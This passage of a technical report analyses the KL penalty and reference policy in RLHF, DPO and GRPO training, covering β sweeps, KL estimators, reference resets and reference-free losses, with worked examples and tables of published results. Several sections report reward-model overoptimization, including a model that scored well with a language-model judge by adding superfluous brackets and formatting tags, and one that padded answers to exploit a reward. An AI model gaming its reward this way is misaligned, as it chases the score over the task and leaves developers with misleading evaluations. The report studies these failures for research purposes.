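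In the earlier mathematics example, the correct answer B had prior odds of 1 to 10 against the mistake A, so B becomes more likely than A once β falls below 1/ln 10, or about 0.43. C had prior odds of 1 to 90 against A, so it overtakes A only once β falls below 1/ln 90, or about 0.22. The formula also works for groups of responses that share a reward, if one uses each group's total probability. B and C together overtake A once β falls below about 0.46.

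For language models, it is usually better to compare groups of answers than single answers, because the probability of one long text depends so heavily on its exact wording. If a better kind of answer, taken as a group, is 50 nats less likely under the reference policy than the usual kind and earns one more point of reward, the exact optimal policy favors it only when β is below 0.02. Even with β that low, a real training run would almost certainly never sample such an answer, so the model could not learn to prefer it.

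### A sweep of β in DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B (the second is called Tulu 2) at five values of β, using each starting model as its own reference. They trained on about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. In the main test, AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 804 instructions with answers GPT-4 had written, and the score corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. The researchers also measured how often each policy gave a higher probability to the better answer in a held-out pair.

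| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Mistral ranks better answer higher | Tulu 2 ranks better answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Mistral did best with a penalty strength β of 0.01, and Tulu 2 with 0.02. Earlier developers had used 0.1 for both models, so their penalty was probably too strong. But halving Tulu 2's best β lowered its score below its pre-DPO level, and halving it again produced a degenerate model with no usable score.

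At β = 0.1, training raised the odds of the better answer over the worse one in 72% of pairs for Mistral and 77% for Tulu 2. Yet the policies ranked only about half of the pairs correctly, because many of the shifts were too small to reverse the reference's preference for the worse answer. At β = 0.005, the odds improved in a similar share of pairs (77% for Mistral and 75% for Tulu 2), but the shifts were large enough for the policies to rank about 70% correctly.

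Higher ranking accuracy didn't mean a better model, since both policies ranked pairs most accurately at the β value where one degenerated and the other lost a quarter of its peak score. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β caused extreme probability changes in more tokens, which they think made the models unstable. The ranking test uses answers the policy didn't write, so a policy can begin to write badly without its ranking accuracy falling.

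### Reward against KL

Under a weak penalty, a policy can get worse by exploiting errors in the reward, even if it still writes well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

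The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores:

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · ln d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and are unrelated to the penalty strength. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1 for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

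In their experiments, the KL penalty only determined where a run ended up on this curve and did not improve the curve itself. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no penalty. When they added one, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same while the proxy score rose, so the gap widened. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on other training settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar limit in a sweep on a 1-billion-parameter model, where a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The penalty restricts the policy's movement equally in every direction, including those in which the reward model is reliable.

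Methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. Liu and colleagues' scores also rise and then fall as β shrinks.

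How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can raise the average reward by more than

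σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the reference, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference can't raise this ceiling.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With the smallest proxy, the best gold score rose almost linearly with √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. More data therefore helps slowly, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra KL.

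Aouad and colleagues also approximated the target distribution without training a policy, by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt from the reference and reweighting them by the exponentiated proxy reward. The best gold score followed the same law. The limit on useful KL therefore comes from the reward model's errors and would remain even if training were perfect.

Their result gives a rough idea of what β should be. For normally distributed rewards, the exact optimum has a KL of σ²/(2β²). Setting this equal to ln M, and ignoring p, gives β = σ/√(2 ln M), or 0.25σ for 3,000 comparisons and 0.20σ for 300,000. So a hundred times as much data would justify only a slightly weaker penalty. The same formula gives an optimum more than 500 nats from the reference for Ziegler and colleagues' lowest β, 0.03 with σ = 1. The formula is unreliable that far from the reference, but a run with such a weak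 penalty clearly relies on stopping long before the optimum.

### Sweeps with verifiable rewards

A program that checks answers makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, so developers can use a much smaller β with it. *AGPO* (2026) compares β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. First-attempt accuracy was highest without a penalty on all five benchmarks, but by small margins. As β increased, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.8% to 76.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 30.1% to 29.2% to 28.5% on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest. However, the runs without a penalty got noticeably worse if they went on for hundreds of steps.

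These differences seem to have little to do with the balance between prior and reward. At β = 0.001, a correct answer's one-point reward lead adds 1,000 nats to its log-odds over an incorrect one, and at 0.0005 it adds 2,000. Either is enough to outweigh the prior odds on almost any problem the model can solve at all, so the optimal policies at the two settings would be about equally accurate. If the differences aren't just noise, the penalty more likely affected how fast and how steadily the models learned.

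*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares larger values, 0.001 and 0.04, in GRPO training. The smaller β did better on three of four measures, including image classification (56.3 against 53.9). With the larger β, the model gave very long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps before it recovered. That is odd, because a stronger pull toward the reference should make nonsense less likely. The paper doesn't explain it, but the way GRPO code computes the penalty may have contributed.

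### Estimating the penalty from samples

Let δ be the log ratio ln[π/π_ref] for one sample, which can be a whole response or a single token. Training code commonly uses one of three estimates of the KL divergence:

K1 = δ

K2 = δ²/2

K3 = exp(−δ) + δ − 1

K1 has the right average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it varies a great deal between samples. K3, the estimate described earlier for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has the same average. K2 has the wrong average but varies less when the two policies are close. InstructGPT used K1, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), while DeepSeekMath, the model for which DeepSeek devised GRPO, used K3.

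An estimate of the penalty can be right on average and still train the model wrongly, because training follows the penalty's gradient, the direction of change that alters it fastest. Changing the policy changes the average penalty over its own samples in two ways: each sample gets a different estimate, and the policy produces the samples with different frequencies. Putting the estimate in the loss function and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward, as in InstructGPT, captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that several popular implementations differentiate the estimate in the loss and so don't apply the penalty their developers intended.

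The error shows up in the two-response example from the start of the report, where the policy has moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. The reverse KL falls at a rate of 2.20 as the first response becomes more likely, and this rate is the strength of its pull back toward the reference. The table compares that strength with the average pull under each method. Its last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators*, in which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

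| Estimate and placement | Pull toward the reference | Penalty it applies | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | None, only added noise | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | 2.20 | Reverse KL, as intended | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | 0.60 | Neither form of KL | Partial or full collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.60 | Forward KL | Stable |

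Putting K3 in the reward can even push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives the first response a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, but the policy has drifted to 0.1 and 0.9. K3 is then 5.8 for the first response and 1.3 for the second. Subtracting these from the reward penalizes the response that the reference prefers more than the other, so the policy drifts further. Shah and colleagues saw collapse at every β they tried and attribute it to high bias and variance. This reversal is one way the bias can cause harm.

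Shah and colleagues tested β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and lower values gave higher accuracy in both stable set-ups. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave Qwen relative gains over K3 in the loss of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, subjects outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. In asynchronous training, where the samples come from somewhat outdated versions of the policy, a small penalty of 0.005 in either stable form prevented instability that appeared without one. This is a reason to keep some penalty even when a checker supplies the reward.

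Tang and Munos found less difference in practice. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss reached about the same reward at each KL as the correct gradient. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal. The methods gave different results when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it started far from. Accounting for the effect of early tokens on later ones also helped in that test. An early token can lead the policy into text to which the reference assigns low probability, and code that differentiates the penalty one token at a time misses this effect.

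### The target that GRPO actually has

K3 in the loss is the standard choice in GRPO, so many reasoning models have trained with a forward KL penalty that their developers may not have intended. Its optimum is not the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Tang and Munos give it as

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the mathematics example at β = 0.1, λ is 1.011 and the mistake A keeps a probability of 0.089. Under the intended penalty it would have 0.0004. When β is small, a response one point below the best keeps roughly β times its reference probability, whereas reverse KL would cut it exponentially. B and C still have equal rewards and so keep their nine-to-one ratio.

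GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the result again. Vojnovic and Yun work out where the algorithm settles for a question with one better and one worse answer, ignoring its limit on the size of each update. With large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), as long as the reference gave it a nonzero probability, however small. At β = 0.04, then the default in the widely used training library TRL, that is 99.8%. With the same β and a one-point reward lead, the reverse KL objective has a crossover at 25 nats, so it would leave the better answer with a probability below one half if the reference gave it less than about 10⁻¹¹. Vojnovic and Yun's formula has no such crossover for any β below 1.

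## Swapping, resetting and removing the reference policy

Changing β adjusts how strongly the reference policy counts without changing the reference itself. Developers can also replace the reference with another model, use an average of several models, update it during training or remove it. The formula for the target distribution shows how each change affects the prior odds. In practice, training often doesn't reach that target, partly because the starting model influences the result even when it no longer appears in the objective.

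### A stronger model as the reference

When the reference is a different model from the starting model, the target distribution is that reference reweighted by exp(r/β) and does not depend on the starting model. A weak model would therefore have a better target with a strong reference. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 using DPO, with Mistral-7B and Tulu 2 as the starting models and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference. On AlpacaEval 2, the two reference models themselves scored 20.55 and 34.40, far above the starting models' 7.57 and 8.50.

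| Model and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Best score with own SFT model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with Mistral-Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| Mistral with Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| Tulu 2 with Mistral-Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | Degenerate | Degenerate | Degenerate | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 with Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

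Mistral gained four points with Mistral-Instruct as the reference but lost almost a point with Llama 3, even though Llama 3 is a much stronger model. Tulu 2 gained 0.7 points with Llama 3 as the reference, but with Mistral-Instruct it scored lower than before training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the model in training. Mistral-7B and Mistral-Instruct share a base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama-2-7B, a predecessor of Llama 3. This explanation rests on four pairings, and the link between Tulu 2 and Llama 3 is weak because Llama 3 is ten times the size of Tulu 2 and uses a different tokenizer. Liu and colleagues offer no measure of similarity that could have predicted the results. They considered the KL divergence but expected estimates to be too noisy. Mistral's scores with Llama 3 as the reference also fluctuate as β changes, so chance may account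 for some of the differences.

The scores at large β suggest that Mistral was copying the reference more than learning from preferences. At β = 10, a 73% preference should move the log odds only 0.1 nats from the reference, so the exact optimum is almost the same as the reference and the preference labels hardly matter. Mistral still rose from 7.57 to 18.74 at that setting, and it did not pass its reference's score of 20.55 at any β. If so, "compatible" may just mean that a 7-billion-parameter model can copy a close relative of its own size more easily than it can copy a much larger model.

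Using a reference other than the policy's starting model also distorts the start of training, because the log ratios in the DPO loss no longer begin at zero. An average disagreement of 0.1 nats per token between the two models adds up to 30 nats over a 300-token answer. If the log ratios of the two answers in a pair differ by that much, then at β = 1 the loss gives the pair either full weight or almost none at the first training step.

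A reference policy from the same model family as the student can also work badly. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on preferences between actions that a larger teacher had chosen. Each student came from the same family as its teacher, yet using the teacher as the reference gave worse results than using no reference. They point out that the teacher would have to assign probabilities to actions that follow the student's reasoning, which the teacher might never have written.

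### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Even a good reference policy often gives the rejected answer in a pair a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are −3 under the reference and −1 under the policy being trained. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but it has moved 2 nats in the right direction. At β = 1, DPO gives this pair a weight of only 0.12 in the next update, while the same loss without a reference would give it 0.73. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* and call it "premature satisfaction".

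In a comparison of three references based on Llama-3-8B, run on training pairs that Liu and colleagues also used, the stronger references ranked fewer pairs wrongly. But even the best of the three, which had already gone through preference training, got about 45% of the pairs wrong, so a better reference solves only part of the problem.

From the Bayesian point of view, though, the small weight is correct. An 88% preference justifies a shift of 2 nats at β = 1, and the prior odds were 20 to 1 against the preferred answer. The behavior is a fault only if nobody wanted that prior, and usually nobody did, because developers seldom choose a reference policy for its rankings.

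Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, uses the reference policy's log odds when they favor the preferred answer and replaces them with zero otherwise. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks.

However, HyPO no longer updates a single prior. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and the reference gives one of them nine times as often as the other. DPO's optimum keeps the odds at nine to one, and a loss without a reference makes them even. HyPO's optimum is three to one at any β, because its loss uses the reference when a rater picks the answer the reference favors and ignores it when a rater picks the other.

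### Combining several references

A developer can also penalize distance from several models at once. With references π₁ to π_K and positive weights α₁ to α_K that add up to one, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · Σᵢ αᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ)

Writing out the divergences shows that only the references' log probabilities get averaged:

Σᵢ αᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ln π(y|x) − Σᵢ αᵢ ln πᵢ(y|x)]

An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean. Dividing the geometric means by their total over all responses turns them into a probability distribution and adds a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The problem then has a single reference again, and the derivation from earlier in the report gives

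π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ × … × π_K(y|x)^α_K × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues were the first to give this exact solution, in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025). Le and colleagues had earlier maximized a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mean of the references instead. With forward KL penalties, the combined reference is the ordinary average of the probabilities.

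The mathematics problem with one mistake, A, and two correct answers, B and C, shows how much the kind of average matters. Suppose the developer adds a second reference that often gives C and almost never B, and weights the two equally.

| | A (mistake) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Added reference | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.7999 |
| Geometric mean (reverse KL) | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
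| Harmonic mean (lower bound) | 0.94 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary average (forward KL) | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.40 |

Under the geometric mean, B falls from 9% to 0.6% because the added reference almost never gives it. At β = 0.1, the target distribution gives C 97% and B 3%, whereas B had 90% with the original reference alone. The checker scores B and C equally in both cases. If the added reference gave B a probability of exactly zero, the target would too, however small that reference's weight and however high B's reward.

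Aminian and colleagues describe reverse KL as keeping the intersection of what the references support, and forward KL as keeping the union. Which is better depends on why a reference model rarely gives an answer. A careful model may rightly give it low probability, while a narrow one may not have learned the method.

Aminian and colleagues also prove that, with n preference comparisons, the shortfall from the best achievable value of the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n under reverse KL. Their bound for forward KL shrinks only as 1/√n. Both results assume bounded rewards and references that cover the relevant answers well. The work is purely theoretical. Its algorithm collects preference data by sampling from the combined reference, which is difficult in practice for a geometric mean because the normalizing constant is a sum over every possible response. An ordinary average is easy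 to sample from, since a program can pick one of the models at random and have it write the whole answer.

### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum and that the reward and β stay fixed. Then

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

π_n ∝ π_ref · exp(n · r/β)

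After n rounds, the policy is the same as the one from a single run with penalty strength β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.0004, 0.90 and 0.10, the same as one round at β = 0.1. The original reference stays in the formula, so B remains nine times as likely as C after any number of resets. In Bayesian terms, each round updates on the same evidence again.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets offer a benefit that a smaller β doesn't, contrary to this argument. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to train models to summarize Reddit posts. The policy trained against a small proxy reward model, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. They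 reset the reference policy every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

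On Pythia 1B, they also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The two should have the same optimum after five rounds. Around that point, their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Another run kept the original reference and lowered the penalty strength to β/i in round i, which gave each round the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

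Ackermann and colleagues explain the gap by how training proceeds. At the start of each round, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small random changes to its parameters reduce the reward only slightly. The proxy's error on the policy's own summaries falls at the same time. A reset then makes the policy in this region the new reference, so the next round starts where the proxy is more accurate, whereas lowering β doesn't move the reference.

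This account fits their measurements, but the comparison has a flaw. Ackermann and colleagues put their training library's standard KL estimate in the loss. For GRPO that estimate is normally K3, which amounts to forward KL when used in the loss, and the reset algebra doesn't hold for forward KL. In the A/B/C example, halving β from 0.1 lowers the mistake's probability at the forward KL optimum from 0.089 to 0.045, whereas a reset followed by a second round at β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.008. The runs with resets and the runs with a matching schedule may therefore have had different targets. The similar proxy rewards suggest that this difference is at most part of the explanation.

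The benefit of resetting the reference policy didn't carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The model with 0.5 billion parameters won 17.4% of comparisons with resets and 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty. The figures were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new SFT and reward models, resets did best only with the most accurate reward model.

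### Resets in prolonged training

Developers of reasoning models have used resets mainly to keep long runs going. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles for about 16,000 GPU hours, with the KL coefficient β set to 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. Near the end of the first stage, for example, the score on programming contest problems fell sharply. They reset the reference and began the second stage with the same settings, and the scores rose again.

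Each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. Several later stages added data, changed the reward or increased the number of samples per question. The whole training procedure, not just the resets, therefore produced the final gains of 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

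*Scaling Up RL* says the reference policy is reset because the KL term increasingly dominates the loss. That is surprising at such a small β, because a one-point reward lead shifts the log odds by 10,000 nats at the exact optimum, which would therefore be very far from the reference. The K3 estimate may be responsible. If the policy makes a token one nat less likely than the reference does, the penalty on a sample of that token is 0.00007. At 10 nats less likely, the penalty is 2.2, more than the whole reward for a correct answer. Such samples are rare, but the NVIDIA researchers sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A reset returns the log ratio between the policy and the reference to zero for every token.

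### A fixed reference plus a moving one

Resets let the policy drift without limit if training goes on long enough. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose a compromise called DAR. At every step it penalizes distance from both the initial policy π₀, with weight α, and the current policy π_t, with weight 1 − α. By the formula for several references, the combined reference is a geometric mean of the two, and the next policy's target is

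π_{t+1} ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(r/β)

Applying this repeatedly shows where it leads. If every step reached its target, the policy after n steps would be π₀ reweighted by exp(c · r/β), where

c = [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]/α

With α = 1, c is always 1 and the reference is fixed as usual. As α approaches zero, c approaches n, and the method becomes equivalent to resetting the reference at every step. At α = 0.1, c is 6.5 after ten steps and can never exceed 10. The policy therefore settles at the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty strength of αβ. He and colleagues present the moving reference as a way to reach good answers to which the initial policy gives little probability, but in this idealized case a fixed reference with a smaller β would reach the same answers.

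DAR samples several responses per prompt and fine-tunes on all of them, giving more weight to those that score above average and those that the initial policy was more likely to produce. He et al. trained Qwen2-7B with DAR and with GRPO, using a larger model's judgements as the reward, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare each trained model's responses with the starting model's. Averaged over three tasks, DAR won 92.4% of these comparisons and GRPO won 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summarization, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO won 83.0%. The two were practically equal on harmlessness.

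Adding the second penalty to PPO raised its win rate on a helpfulness test from 80.9% to 88.4%. This is better evidence for the moving reference because the rest of the algorithm stayed much the same. The curves of reward against KL are harder to interpret. For DAR, He and colleagues plot the combined penalty rather than the distance from the initial policy. That penalty mostly measures distance from a very recent policy, so it makes DAR seem to have moved less than it has.

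The test without the initial policy is more informative. Lowering α improved the scores and made the responses longer. At α = 0, with only the moving reference left, the policy exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never produced the token that ends a response. Limiting only the size of each step evidently didn't prevent this, but a small permanent pull toward the initial policy did.

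### What a loss without a reference assumes

Leaving the reference out of a preference loss doesn't leave the policy without a prior. Suppose there are N possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 1/N. The ratio of any two reference probabilities is then 1, so the reference disappears from the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) )

The KL divergence of the policy from a uniform reference is ln N minus the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Since ln N is constant, penalizing this divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy, as Liu and colleagues prove for the loss above. The target distribution is then proportional to exp(r/β) alone.

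Choi and colleagues illustrate this prior's effect with a small example. Suppose a teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each training pair consists of two independent choices, one of which is labeled as preferred for reasons unrelated to the action. The common action is then preferred over the rare one exactly as often as the reverse. Without a reference, the loss is lowest when both actions have a probability of 0.5, whereas with a reference the optimum would be the reference's probabilities. They still chose the version without a reference, because a separate imitation term keeps their students close to the teacher.

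A uniform prior makes no sense for whole passages of text. If one passage in 10⁸⁰ is readable English, the prior log-probability of readable text is 184 nats lower than that of gibberish. At β = 0.1, readable text would need a reward 18 points higher to become as likely as gibberish. The prior also favors long responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 50,000 times as many 25-token passages as 24-token ones, so nearly all the probability goes to the longest responses allowed.

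Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on Mistral-7B, along with a third whose reference was the probability the SFT model gives the response when the prompt is left out. Each result is for the best β they tried.

| Reference | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 7.57 | 205 |
| SFT model | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 |
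| None (uniform) | 100 | 12.84 | 745 |

The loss without a reference produced the longest answers, as expected under a uniform prior. Liu and colleagues trace the length to the token that ends a response. The reference-free loss gave that token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but separated good answers from bad ones less clearly.

At the best β, which was 100, a 73% preference should shift the log odds by only 0.01 nats from even, so a policy at the exact optimum would write almost random tokens. The trained model wrote answers good enough to score 12.84, so it must have stopped very far from that optimum. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly by 0.05 nats, the loss on that pair is nearly zero and the pair causes almost no further change. The model stayed coherent because it started from a coherent SFT model and training changed it only a little.

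Other methods without a reference policy add a different safeguard. ORPO, for instance, also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. It scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, better than DPO at the once-standard β of 0.1 but worse than DPO at β = 0.01.

### The starting model as an implicit prior

The reset algebra shows how a starting model can act as a prior when the objective contains no reference at all. PPO and GRPO limit how far each update moves the policy. Treat every update as a short round with a penalty toward the previous policy, and let 1/η be the strength of that penalty. After n updates from a starting policy π₀, the result is

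π_n ∝ π₀ · exp(nη · r)

This is the usual target distribution with the starting model as the reference and a penalty strength β of 1/(nη), so stopping earlier has the same effect as using a larger β. With a checker that gives only 0 or 1, correct answers therefore keep their starting proportions relative to one another, however long training lasts.

Actual gradient updates can depend on the starting model even more strongly. In a simple case, A, B and C each have their own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does for a language model's tokens. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward with no penalty, each score changes at a rate proportional to the answer's current probability, so a common correct answer gains faster than a rare one. By the time the correct answers have a combined probability of 99%, B has gone from nine times as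 likely as C to about 240 times as likely, and C's probability has dropped from 1% to 0.4%, although C is correct. This calculation has no KL penalty to pull the policy back toward the original odds. The numbers would differ in real networks, which share parameters across answers.

Sampling also ties the policy to its starting point. An update can directly reward only answers the policy has produced. If a correct answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and training samples 16 answers to the question on each of ten passes, the chance that the policy ever produces it is 1.6%. Until it does, the answer's probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers.

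A policy can stay close to its starting point even when nothing in the objective requires it to. Yuan and colleagues cite work suggesting that RLHF usually changes a model's parameters little, but they add that removing the reference policy still makes preference training much less robust.

### Recipes with and without the penalty

*Scaling Up RL* lists DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, among 2025 works that argue for removing the KL penalty. Their reason is that a model naturally moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo were trained without the penalty, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

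Ackermann and colleagues tested when it is safe to remove the reference policy. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and scored correctness with either a program or a small language model given the correct answer. Gradient regularization is an alternative that uses no reference policy and instead penalizes the size of the gradient to steer training toward flat regions.

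| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty was unnecessary for the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by eight points. The larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty when a language model was the judge, because it learned to earn high scores by adding superfluous brackets and formatting tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, so a smaller value might have reduced accuracy less where the checker was reliable.

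Training can also collapse when a program supplies the reward. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to teach a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about distances and directions in videos. Training collapsed easily at β = 0, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. They suggest that this kind of task may be the cause. The NVIDIA researchers, who used an equally small penalty, saw the variety of their model's outputs shrink early in training at β = 0 and more slowly with the penalty. They think removing the penalty makes sense mainly for base models, and that a model that can already reason coherently, like theirs, still benefits from it.

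A β of 0.0001 is too small to preserve the reference's prior odds. But both teams used K3 in the loss, and K3 rises steeply when the policy's probability for a token falls close to zero, so even a tiny penalty may guard against sudden collapse.

Gradient regularization did best in all four rows of the GSM8K table and beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm. A reference policy is evidently not the only protection against a flawed reward. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flat region can also be one where the reward is wrong over a wide range of similar answers. In that case, their method could make reward exploitation worse.

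## How the reference policy's biases reach the tuned model

Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea and the reward captures that preference exactly. If the reference policy recommends coffee 80% of the time, the optimally tuned model at β = 1 recommends it about 90% of the time. It is more one-sided than either the people or the reference policy, even though the reward is accurate.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this effect to argue that KL-regularized training has a bias built into its objective. For two answers, their formula is

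p_tuned(y₁) = p_ref(y₁) · p_reward(y₁) / [p_ref(y₁) · p_reward(y₁) + p_ref(y₂) · p_reward(y₂)]

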